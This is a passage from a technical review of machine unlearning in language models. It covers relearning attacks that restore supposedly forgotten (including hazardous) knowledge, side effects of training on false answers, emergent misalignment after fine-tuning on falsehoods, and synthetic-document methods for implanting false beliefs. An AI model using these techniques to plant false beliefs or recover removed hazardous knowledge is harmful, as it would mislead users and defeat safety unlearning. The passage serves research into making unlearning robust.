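At the two lower learning rates, the model relearned nearly everything it had forgotten. At the highest, recovery was incomplete, but unlearning had already destroyed most of the model's accuracy on the retain set, the text it should have kept. Even in the middle row, the model lost 22.4 points on the retain set and 59.1 on the forget set, a ratio of 0.38.

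Training on random labels, which replaces the correct next tokens with random ones, was even less selective. After 100 requests at the middle learning rate, accuracy was close to zero on both sets, and relearning restored it to 80.8% and 65.3%. At the highest rate, both stayed below 5% after relearning. Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. When that activity had changed only a little, relearning easily restored the lost accuracy, even if the model had seemed to forget everything.

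Because the retraining used the forget set, we can't tell from these figures whether the model remembered the data or learned it again. Xu and colleagues varied the retraining data for a model that scored 0% on the forget set after gradient ascent. Its score rose to 79.2% after retraining on the forget set, 75.9% after retraining on the same amount of retain data, and 65.7% after retraining on unrelated text. The unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, but the model had collapsed, so part of the gain was probably a restored general ability to predict text. A model that had never read the abstracts would still predict many of their words correctly, and we would need its score to know how much of the 65.7% was memory.

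### Comparing with a model that never knew

Several later experiments include a model retrained without the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui et al. (2025) tested image classifiers and found that accuracy on the forgotten examples recovered after fine-tuning for a wide variety of unlearning methods, but stayed at 50% for a classifier retrained from scratch without those examples. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. It applies the same update to the retrained and unlearned models and counts only the difference between them.

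How much forgotten knowledge returns also depends on what the retraining data resembles. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on a handful of retain examples, too few to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4%. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, a few forgotten or related examples restored the knowledge in full, but unrelated ones did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to sentence structure. Harmless text can bring back forgotten content if its sentences are built like the forgotten ones, so the paper suggests paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning. UnSTAR already trains on many paraphrases of each question, which might give it some protection.

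Some newer methods resist retraining better. Guo and colleagues believe that ordinary unlearning changes a few layers, which then hide knowledge still stored in others. Their method takes the blocks of layers most involved in the forgotten facts and puts them back into the original model. It then freezes everything else and unlearns again, so the blocks themselves have to change. On Years, accuracy after retraining was 36.0%, compared with 68.3% for plain gradient difference. The advantage was much smaller on some datasets with a second model.

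*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports stronger resistance to relearning. After unlearning five topics and retraining on two of them, its model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Within a single topic, retraining on 10 questions restored the answer to one of the remaining 10. These tests are small, but they show that retraining on some forgotten facts doesn't always bring back most of the others.

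### No test with rationales

None of these relearning tests covers anti-samples with rationales, since RIA, random labels and AltPO all leave them out. The effect of UnSTAR's explanations or CiPO's false traces on recovery is therefore unknown. A rationale might spread the change across more of the model's knowledge of a subject and make it harder to reverse. It might also teach the model a distinctive pattern of inventing justifications, which a little retraining on true answers could suppress.

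The Years questions would suit an experiment on this, since models know the dates from pretraining. One copy of the model would train on the wrong dates alone, and another on the same dates with an invented reason for each. The reasons would need screening, because a reason for one false date could mention another event in the set, and then the facts in T and V would no longer be independent.

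## RWKU+ and the side effects of training on false answers

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues measured what else a model loses when it is made to forget a fact, which relearning tests don't show. Of the three families of unlearning, training on false answers did the most harm. It removed more of the model's knowledge of related subjects than suppression or refusal training did, and afterwards the model did much worse on a hallucination benchmark. They attribute the lost knowledge to false examples that contradict one another, and the worse benchmark results to a general habit of making things up. Their results clearly show the damage, but the evidence for these two causes is weaker.

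### Forgetting Stephen King but not Jack Nicholson

The experiments use the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, which Jin, Cao and colleagues introduced in *RWKU* (2024). From a list of famous people, they kept the 200 with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 wrote questions from those pages, and they kept the ones that Llama 3 8B could already answer. The forget set has 13,131 questions. Some are ordinary questions, some are fill-in-the-blank sentences, and more than half are attacks of nine kinds, such as asking in Spanish, telling the model to play a historian, or reversing the question so that the famous person is the answer.

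The retain set has 11,379 questions about "neighbors", the things that the person's Wikipedia page links to. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still answer that Jack Nicholson plays Jack Torrance in the film. This test is demanding because the two facts are closely related.

Jin and colleagues supply only the person's name, because whoever does the unlearning often can't get the original training data. The model writes the text it will be trained on. To get a true biography of Stephen King, for example, they tell the model that it knows him very well. To get a false one, they tell it that it doesn't know him at all and should make up a biography.

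Ye and colleagues kept these people and questions in their extended version, RWKU+. They added retain cost, a similar measure for hallucination, a way to detect conflicting training examples, and a procedure for writing false biographies that agree with one another. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

### What each method cost

Before unlearning, Llama 3 answered about 92% of both sets correctly. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 0.455 on the forget set and 0.128 on the retain set, so its retain cost, the second loss divided by the first, was

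$$C_r=\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}=\frac{0.128}{0.455}\approx 0.28$$

For AltPO, which trains the model to prefer several false answers to the true one, the same calculation gives 0.394/0.643, or 0.61. The full results are below, with Llama 3 in the first three columns of numbers.

| Method | What the training does | Forget loss | Retain loss | Retain cost | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
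| Gradient ascent | Makes true text less likely | 0.455 | 0.128 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | The same, with shrinking updates | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Rejection tuning | Imitates "I don't know" | 0.406 | 0.179 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | Prefers a refusal to the original reply | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DPO with false biographies | Prefers a false biography to the original reply | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
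| Plain counterfactual tuning | Imitates false biographies | 0.299 | 0.389 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| AltPO | Prefers false answers to the true one | 0.643 | 0.394 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

(For DPO with refusals on Llama 3, the printed accuracies give smaller losses than the printed differences, and a cost of 0.49.)

Plain counterfactual tuning had a retain cost above 1 on both models, which means they lost more of what they should have kept than of what they should have forgotten.

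A ratio can mislead when methods forget different amounts, because the last facts about a person may be harder to remove without damage than the first. But the false biographies also did more damage than methods that forgot nearly the same amount, so the extra damage is not just a product of the formula. On Llama 3, NPO left forget accuracy at 35% and retain accuracy at 73%, while DPO with false biographies left them at 37% and 41%. On Mistral, four methods lowered forget accuracy by between 0.50 and 0.54. Retain accuracy fell by about 0.25 with gradient ascent and rejection tuning, 0.37 with AltPO, and 0.45 with the false biographies.

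The 2024 benchmark paper had found much the same thing. When Jin and colleagues trained all of Llama 3's weights, gradient ascent and DPO with false biographies both lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. The neighbor score fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with DPO. These drops give retain costs of 0.31 and 0.94, close to the 2026 figures.

On Llama 3, plain counterfactual tuning and AltPO did almost equal damage to the retain set, but AltPO produced more than twice as much forgetting, which is why plain counterfactual tuning looks far worse in the table. Imitation without a penalty on the true answer also produced little forgetting in the AltPO and CiPO experiments, so part of the 1.30 reflects the weakness of the method rather than harm from the false biographies.

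The comparison may also be unfair to AltPO. Mekala and colleagues discussed the 2024 result and concluded that DPO had taught the model to hallucinate about people it was supposed to remember. To prevent this, they added a retain term, which trains the model on correct answers from the retain set at the same time. Ye and colleagues don't describe a retain term for any of the seven methods, and the benchmark provides no retain text for one. On TOFU, AltPO with the retain term kept all of the model's measured utility. TOFU's utility questions are less closely tied to the forgotten authors, so this doesn't prove that the term would prevent the side effects here. Still, 0.61 is probably higher than AltPO would score if used as its designers intended.

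### False biographies that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues suggest that inconsistent false examples cause the severe damage to knowledge the model should retain. These methods need many false examples about each person, and a model that writes each one separately may produce contradictory ones. One biography might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo.

They call this an explicit conflict. If $\phi(x)$ is the set of factual claims in example $x$, an explicit conflict exists when a claim in $\phi(x_i)$ directly contradicts a claim in $\phi(x_j)$. In an implicit conflict, no two claims directly contradict each other, but together they break some rule about the world. If one example changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, the resulting family may be impossible. Implicit conflicts are harder to spot because comparing every pair of claims can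 miss a conflict that takes three claims to produce.

Conflicts in free text are difficult to count, so Ye and colleagues compared gradients instead. For each biography $i$ they computed the gradient $g_i$, which gives the direction in which training on it would change the weights, and then the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients. When this is negative, a small training step that makes one biography more likely makes the other less likely. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true biographies had negative similarity, compared with nearly half the pairs of unconstrained false ones. Earlier research on multi-task training found that opposed gradients cancel out, make training unstable and change the weights more than necessary. Ye and colleagues suggest that this excess change damages the neighbors.

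There is another possible reason for the pattern, though. LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which makes the first gradients uninformative, so they trained the model for 100 steps on other false biographies of the same person before measuring anything. Once a model has fully learned a set of examples, their gradients add up to zero. It follows that

$$\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j=-\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

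so the gradients must be opposed on balance, even if no two examples disagree about anything. A hundred small steps would not get that far, but they move the model in that direction for false biographies and not for true ones. The true passages might then agree partly because they all pull the model back towards what it knew before. Repeating the measurement after a warm-up on neutral text would show how much this matters.

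### Making the biographies agree

To test whether contradictions cause the damage, Ye and colleagues wrote false biographies that share one story. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Extract every checkable fact from the person's real biography, such as birth date, birthplace, education and relatives, and list them as a profile.
2. Have a language model replace these facts with false ones that fit together. If the new birthplace is Beijing, the new country has to be China.
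3. Have a language model write 500 varied passages from the false profile. A text search then checks each passage against the profile, and the model rewrites any that fail.

The check covers only what is in the profile. If two passages invent different titles for King's first novel and the profile doesn't mention novels, both will pass.

The gradients became much more similar. Their average pairwise similarity was 0.694, and hardly any pairs were negative. Some of this would happen anyway when 500 passages repeat the same few facts, but the aim was for the gradients to share a direction.

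They then trained Llama 3 on mixtures of consistent and unconstrained biographies. They report the accuracies but not the retain costs. The retain costs in the last column were calculated for this report from those accuracies, using the starting values of 0.923 on the forget set and 0.921 on the retain set.

| Share of consistent biographies | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost (calculated here) |
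|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

With no consistent biographies, the side-effect ratio is (0.921 − 0.572)/(0.923 − 0.488), or 0.80. With only consistent biographies, it is (0.921 − 0.566)/(0.923 − 0.376), or 0.65. Consistency helped, but the ratio is still more than twice the 0.28 of gradient ascent.

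Removing the contradictions helped only by making the model forget more about the target. Retain accuracy was 0.572 at the start and 0.566 at the end. It should have risen if conflicting gradients had been damaging the model's other knowledge, so the result gives little support to that explanation. The extra forgetting makes sense if 500 passages that agree teach a false story better than 500 that contradict each other.

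Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory samples spoils the result, because forget accuracy dropped only once all of them were removed. However, most of the improvement in retention had already appeared at 90%, where retain accuracy was the highest in the table. Each row seems to come from a single run, so the jump between 90% and 100% could be partly due to chance.

The first row is more puzzling. It appears to be plain counterfactual tuning on unconstrained biographies, as in the main comparison, yet it lowers retain performance by 0.80 instead of 1.30. That difference is about three times the gain from making every biography agree. The mixing experiment has its own stated learning rate and number of passes, and the main comparison may have used different ones. If so, those settings affect retain performance more than consistency does.

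AltPO doesn't fit the explanation well either. It deliberately trains on contradictory answers, yet its retain cost of 0.61 is slightly below that of the fully consistent biographies. When Mekala and colleagues increased the number of conflicting answers per question from one to five, forgetting improved and utility stayed at 0.62. Contradictory answers may do much less harm when training also lowers the probability of the true answer than when the model only learns to imitate. Nobody has tried AltPO with five answers that agree.

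### Wrong answers to unrelated questions

The second problem, which Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover, concerns questions that have nothing to do with the forgotten person. They compare it to the way refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests. A model that has practised inventing a life for Stephen King might start inventing answers about other things. In their definition, spillover occurs when the unlearned model is more likely than the original to give something other than the right answer $a^*$ to an unrelated question $q$:

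$$P\big(f_\theta(q)\neq a^*\big)>P\big(f_{\theta_0}(q)\neq a^*\big)$$

They say this differs from ordinary forgetting because it involves making things up. The inequality doesn't distinguish the two, since a model that has forgotten the answer or refuses to give it also satisfies the inequality.

They measured this with a benchmark that Li, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *HaluEval* (2023). It has 5,000 ChatGPT replies that people checked for hallucinations, and 30,000 false samples that ChatGPT wrote for question answering, dialogue and summaries. In its standard test, a model sees a question with either a right or a false answer and has to say whether the answer contains a hallucination. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened a certain concert hall, and the answer shown is either "Conservative" or "Labour Party".

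Ye and colleagues report a "non-hallucination rate" on this benchmark but don't explain how they scored it. If they used the standard test, a lower score would mean that the model had become worse at recognising false statements, but not necessarily that it produced more of them.

Hallucination cost is the drop in this rate, $\Delta_R$, divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set:

$$C_h=\frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_f}$$

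| Method | Rate, Llama 3 | Hallucination cost | Rate, Mistral | Hallucination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | | 0.819 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| DPO with false biographies | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
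| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.706 | 0.77 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |

Two of the ratios for Llama 3 differ from the published ones. For plain counterfactual tuning, the rate fell by 0.326 and forget accuracy by 0.299, which gives 1.09, but the paper reports 1.235. For DPO with false biographies, it reports 0.499, but its figures give 0.47. The methods rank in the same order with either set of values.

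On Llama 3, all three methods that use false answers lowered the rate from 0.71 to about 0.45 or lower, while gradient ascent and NPO lowered it by only about 0.05.

Refusal training seems to make Llama 3 more truthful, with its truthfulness rate rising as high as 0.918. Ye and colleagues doubt that this is a real improvement, because the models had also begun to refuse unrelated questions. A refusal contains no false statement, so it probably scores as a success on the benchmark, and a model that refused everything might get a perfect score.

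The results are less clear for Mistral, where the rate fell by almost the same amount after plain counterfactual tuning (0.113) as after DPO with refusals (0.104). Plain counterfactual tuning has the larger drop relative to the amount forgotten, mainly because it made Mistral forget so little. AltPO and DPO with false biographies did clearly worse than the suppression and refusal methods on both models, so the evidence against them is stronger.

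Jin and colleagues had also warned about this in 2024, writing that DPO on made-up text "encourages the model to generate hallucinations". When they trained all of Llama 3's weights, its score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 53.5 to 25.8 after DPO, compared with 52.5 after gradient ascent. The score didn't fall when they used LoRA, but the model also forgot much less. It didn't fall for Phi-3 either, but that smaller model scored only 15.1 to begin with.

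It's also unclear whether consistent biographies would help with hallucination, because the hallucination results don't include them. In the mixing experiment, the TriviaQA score was 0.475 without consistent biographies and 0.441 with only consistent biographies, so they may be slightly worse for the model's knowledge of other facts.

### A habit of inventing, or facts that interfere

Training on falsehoods may not be what teaches a model to make things up, because models also start giving wrong answers after learning new facts that are true. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy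 held steady.

Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about two kinds of names. Some were plausible, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece, and others were random codes. Learning about Bergadena led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the codes did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. If the model had merely learned to make up answers, the codes should have done as much damage as the plausible names. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

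This could explain much of what happened on RWKU. Training a model on a new life story for Stephen King would disturb what it knows about other novelists and about the films of his books, whether or not it learned any general habit. If so, errors should be more common on subjects close to the forgotten person than on distant ones. Breaking down the hallucination results by subject would help decide between the two explanations.

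One detail may instead support the habit explanation. Kaplan and colleagues almost eliminated the forgetting by training only the attention layers, which move information between words, but the model then learned hardly any of the new facts. Ye and colleagues also attached their LoRA matrices only to attention layers, yet the damage was severe. Perhaps their models changed how they answer more than what they know. The two set-ups differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

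Interference would have a cheaper remedy than rewriting the false biographies. Kaplan and colleagues took a copy of the model early in training, froze it, and penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions:

$$L=L_{task}+\lambda L_{distill}$$

where $L_{task}$ is the ordinary training loss and $L_{distill}$ measures the drift. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Unlearning would need a small change, because a frozen copy that remembers King's birthplace would keep pulling the model back to it. The penalty would have to leave out the forget set. That amounts to the KL retain term that Yao and colleagues used for unlearning in 2023, and it needs no extra false text.

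### Whether consistent samples are too expensive

Ye and colleagues also object to counterfactual tuning on practical grounds. Someone has to prepare plausible false text, and making it consistent takes even more work, in which a language model writes and rewrites passages. They say that suppression and refusal training don't require such text.

That is hard to accept on their own benchmark. RWKU comes with no training text, so the standard set-up also has a language model write biographies for gradient ascent and NPO, and questions for rejection tuning. Jin and colleagues tried using Wikipedia pages for gradient ascent instead. With LoRA, the model's own biographies led to more forgetting and less damage to the neighbors than the Wikipedia pages did. Generated text can therefore be useful even when none of it needs to be false.

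Training on false answers was not especially slow. On consumer graphics cards, training a model to forget one person took about 2 minutes with rejection tuning, 8 with gradient ascent, 10 with plain counterfactual tuning, 11 with AltPO and 15 with NPO. DPO with refusals was the slowest, at 37 minutes.

Consistency adds expense. At 500 passages each, 200 people would need 100,000 passages, plus replacements for those that fail the check. Ye and colleagues don't report the running time or the failure rate. But the target model can write the passages itself, as it did in their experiments, so there is no need to pay for a stronger one. For a company with a handful of deletion requests, the expense would probably be small. The main difficulty is knowledge that doesn't fit into a profile, such as the plot of a novel or the causes of a war. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't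 yet extend to it.

Their other argument is stronger. Developers can partly fix excessive refusals with some extra training on harmless questions, but making a model more truthful takes a lot of work, so it isn't worth damaging truthfulness to delete one person's details.

The reason to train on a false answer, however, is to control what the model says afterwards. Suppression can leave a model producing gibberish, as Mekala and colleagues showed, and RWKU's forget score gives no credit for a sensible reply. A model that answers a question about King with nonsense scores as well as one that names a plausible wrong town. The comparison therefore measures the drawbacks of a controlled replacement but not its benefit.

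The side effects of training on false answers seem too large to justify using it to remove what a model knows about a famous person, unless a retain term reduces them. When the reply must look normal, AltPO with a retain term is probably a better choice than any method that imitates false biographies. CiPO's small drop in retain performance, about 0.08 on one model, suggests that a retain term can greatly reduce the side effects. However, CiPO also trained on the retain questions behind that figure, so a proper test would use questions about neighboring knowledge outside the training data.

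### What this predicts for written rationales

Ye and colleagues did not test UnSTAR, and none of the seven methods they tested attaches a written reason to a false answer. Their two explanations still lead to predictions about UnSTAR.

If contradictions damage the model, UnSTAR should cause this damage, because its anti-samples put Harry Potter in many different schools. Rationales would increase the damage by adding more claims. A hundred anti-samples with one claim each contain 4,950 pairs of claims that might conflict, and with four claims each they contain 79,800. Most pairs would be harmless, but the number to check grows roughly with the square of the number of claims.

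The consistent-biography procedure would not suit UnSTAR's most distinctive goal. Sinha and colleagues want to cut the link between Harry and Hogwarts and keep everything else, but the procedure replaces a person's whole profile, which is fine when the model should forget Stephen King entirely. A rationale in which Harry attends school in North America is internally consistent, but it contradicts the true facts about his teachers and friends that the model is supposed to keep. The definition of knowledge conflict covers only clashes among the false samples, so a consistent set of anti-samples could still conflict with the retain set.

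The two accounts of hallucination differ over which rationales are dangerous. If the model learns a habit of inventing, any persuasive false rationale should make hallucination worse, since it gives the model more practice at defending a falsehood. If similar facts interfere with each other, the danger depends on what the rationale mentions. The Ilvermorny rationale brings in a second fictional school and its reputation, so it would put more of the model's real knowledge at risk than "Harry Potter attends Mystic School", which involves very little of that knowledge.

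UnSTAR has some protection against these side effects because it also trains on correct answers to the retain questions. Its high utility score on WPU is evidence against a very large loss of retained knowledge. But its hallucination score covers only the forgotten people, so it doesn't show whether the training makes the model invent answers to unrelated questions. Someone could test this by asking unrelated questions of models trained with and without rationales, and counting made-up answers separately from refusals.

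## Training a model against what it believes

Training on falsehoods may have worse side effects than wrong answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a language model on harmful data from one narrow subject can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Other teams have since produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Developers can easily avoid data like that, but anyone who uses anti-samples deliberately trains on false answers, most of which look harmless.

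Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that harmless falsehoods can also cause emergent misalignment, and that the effect grows with how strongly the falsehood contradicts what the model already knows. They studied updating facts, not unlearning, but their training resembles UnSTAR's. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on questions paired with false answers it had written itself.

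### Five levels of wrongness

The questions covered school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to answer each question wrongly, and the model then rewrote its answers three times, making them worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. They removed the prompts before training, so the model trained only on the questions and answers. A control set had correct answers.

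When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a model answered Madrid at level one, London at level three, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level five. The levels are rough, since London doesn't seem more wrong than Madrid. In arithmetic, they depend on the reasoning as well as the final number. For a problem whose answer is 108, the level-three solution gives 324 and the level-five solution gives 240. The level-five answer is closer, but its working starts from 10% where the problem says 90% and then multiplies by a half.

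In this research, "belief" is shorthand for two measurements. The first is the probability the model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question, where the options are the true answer and a wrong answer from each level. The second comes from a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones.

The main model was Qwen3.6-27B. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst errors. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). General knowledge scores barely changed, so the misaligned answers don't seem to come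 from a general loss of ability.

After training, the model's answers were about as wrong as the ones it was trained on. But when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer more probability than the false ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this mismatch internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment, because a model that learns to state things it still represents as false may be learning to be dishonest in general. In support of this, they found that the model's internal activity shifted most in the directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

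However, this experiment can't separate the effect of training a model on answers it disbelieves from the effect of training it on wrong answers. The worst answers are also the strangest, and training on absurdities might teach a model to play an unreliable character regardless of what it believes. Lynch and colleagues also found the mismatch between stated and chosen answers in the Harry Potter model, which had undergone unlearning.

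### One false fact, told in two ways

The next experiment is closer to unlearning because it changes one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the untrained model held, according to the probe. The other eight were all events from after the model's training data ended, so a false version would not have contradicted anything the model held. The 12 included Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Germany's cannabis law, and facts about Pluto and mitochondria.

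For each fact they wrote 120 questions that did not assume either version. Some asked about the fact directly and others only touched on it, such as a request from someone in London to plan a long weekend in Paris. The model answered them under three different system prompts, which the researchers again removed before training:

| Set of answers | What the prompt told the model about Brexit |
|---|---|
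| True | Leave won and Britain left, which the model knows with complete confidence |
| Instructed false | Answer questions on this subject incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admit that this is false |
| Immersive false | Remain won, with an account of what followed, and the model knows this to be true |

To measure how much of the original belief survived training, they compared the probe's average score for true statements of the fact, $\bar{s}_{true}$, with its average score for the false version:

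$$m=\frac{\bar{s}_{true}-\bar{s}_{false}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated text. Suppose the true statements score 2.0, the false ones score 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 1. Then $m$ is 1.5, and the true statements still score well above the false ones. If training lowers the true statements' score to 0.8 and raises the false ones' score to 1.2, $m$ falls to −0.4 and the false statements score higher.

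All the models trained on the instructed answers learned to state the false fact, but they differed in how much of the true belief survived. Models that kept more of the true belief became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. Pluto seems to be excluded from the 0.96 figure, and there the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. With only a dozen facts, the standard formula gives a range of about 0.35 to 0.93 for the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.77.

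The immersive answers caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, mitochondria, the two versions tied on the AISI questions, but the immersive one still did better on the other questions. The immersive answers also left most models with a negative $m$. But belief can't be the whole explanation, because in the immersive models misalignment rose more slowly as surviving belief increased. The two versions differed most on Pluto, mitochondria and the world's largest ocean, and hardly at all on Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Perhaps a story helps most with facts so well established that an assertion alone can't displace them.

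### Controls and limits

Models trained on the true answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as the original model, so neither the question format nor the fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked other abilities for two of the facts, and general knowledge stayed within about one point of the original. Models trained on the instructed answers scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than the controls trained on true answers. They complied with harmful requests slightly more often than those controls after the Brexit training and slightly less often after the cannabis-law training, so there was no general rise in compliance.

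Screening the training text would not have caught the problem. Two automatic filters flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact set, although both flagged more than 75% of the bad medical and financial advice. Measuring dishonesty and similar traits in the data before training distinguished false sets from true ones, but couldn't show which false set would do more harm. Anyone using anti-samples would have to test the trained model.

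The study covers only supervised LoRA training on Qwen and Gemma models. This training is close to UnSTAR and plain counterfactual tuning, but the study doesn't test the preference optimization used in AltPO and CiPO, or any model that reasons before it answers. Most unlearning methods also train on correct answers from a retain set, which might reduce the effect or only hide it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which adding harmless data made emergent misalignment disappear from general tests but not from prompts resembling the training data. For an unlearned model, such prompts would be questions about the forgotten subject.

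### How deeply a false fact can take hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already studied whether a model treats an implanted falsehood as true or merely repeats it. They tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements. They call the combination belief depth.

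One of their 24 false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To see how far the belief spread, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the belief, they had another model argue against it over four turns, or told the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles.

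Three methods of implanting a false belief were tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Putting the falsehood in the system prompt worked well until someone challenged the claim. Editing the weights directly worked badly throughout. The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents were all consistent with one detailed story. Most beliefs implanted this way survived the challenges, but those that contradicted basic science were fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

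Slocum and colleagues also changed the documents to see what made them work. Agreement with the story and clear statements of the false fact helped a lot. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference. Varied documents did no better than paraphrases of the story when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but they greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. The false belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

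Their results are also a reason to be careful with truthfulness probes. On a standard probe, falsehoods from the system prompt looked much like true statements, even though models often abandoned them under pressure. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the same general kind of probe, so a low score for surviving belief doesn't prove that the false belief was robust. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out that current measures also can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that a model told to pretend a falsehood was true gave it up when instructed to scrutinise its own reasoning, while most models trained on documents did not.

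It's hard to get the same robustness without training on each falsehood. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training a model to accept whatever facts appear in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but in longer conversations the beliefs were still less robust than those instilled by training on synthetic documents.

### What this suggests about misleading rationales

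None of these experiments was about unlearning, so any lesson for misleading rationales is an inference. The most plausible one is that training on a false answer alone tends to hide the true belief, while training on a coherent account is more likely to replace it. That would be a reason to write rationales even if they don't speed up unlearning, but rationales like UnSTAR's, which only restate the false answer, would be of little use.

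UnSTAR may make the riskier outcome more likely because it stops training as soon as the answer changes. Its model can then state a falsehood while keeping much of its original belief, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most misalignment in models like that. UnSTAR also trained its model to name many different schools for Harry Potter, so no single false answer could replace the original belief. AltPO and CiPO train against the true answer, but nobody has measured whether this reduces the model's belief in that answer or only stops the model from giving it.

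Some direct evidence indicates that false substitutes can leave the truth in place. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) tested Liu and colleagues' revised "Who's Harry Potter" method, which trains on averaged predictions about other people. After unlearning, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 74.3% to 36.7%, still above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Sun and colleagues describe such methods as obfuscation because the methods add false links without removing the true one. They also classify UnSTAR as obfuscation but did not test it.

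Training on a coherent false story may also fail to remove the true fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false baking temperature in a reasoning model, and in one example its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. Such a model would have adopted the false fact while still revealing the true one. Finding out how much of the original fact remained would require a relearning test on a model trained with coherent stories.

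Training a model on a made-up story also changes its answers about related facts. Slocum and colleagues wanted the false temperature to affect estimates about ovens and bakeries, but in unlearning, such changes could harm performance on the retain set. A story in which Remain won the Brexit referendum, for example, would also imply different trade rules and travel arrangements for Britain. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a model that had unlearned Wilhelm Wattenbach placed Rantzau, the German town where he was born, in New York State. A rationale detailed enough to replace one belief may therefore be poorly suited to removing a single fact without changing others.

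An experiment could test all of this by comparing false answers without rationales, false answers with rationales, and one coherent story for each fact. It would need to measure how much of the original belief survives, how often the model gives misaligned answers, and how accurate it is on neighboring facts.

### Is a false answer dishonest?

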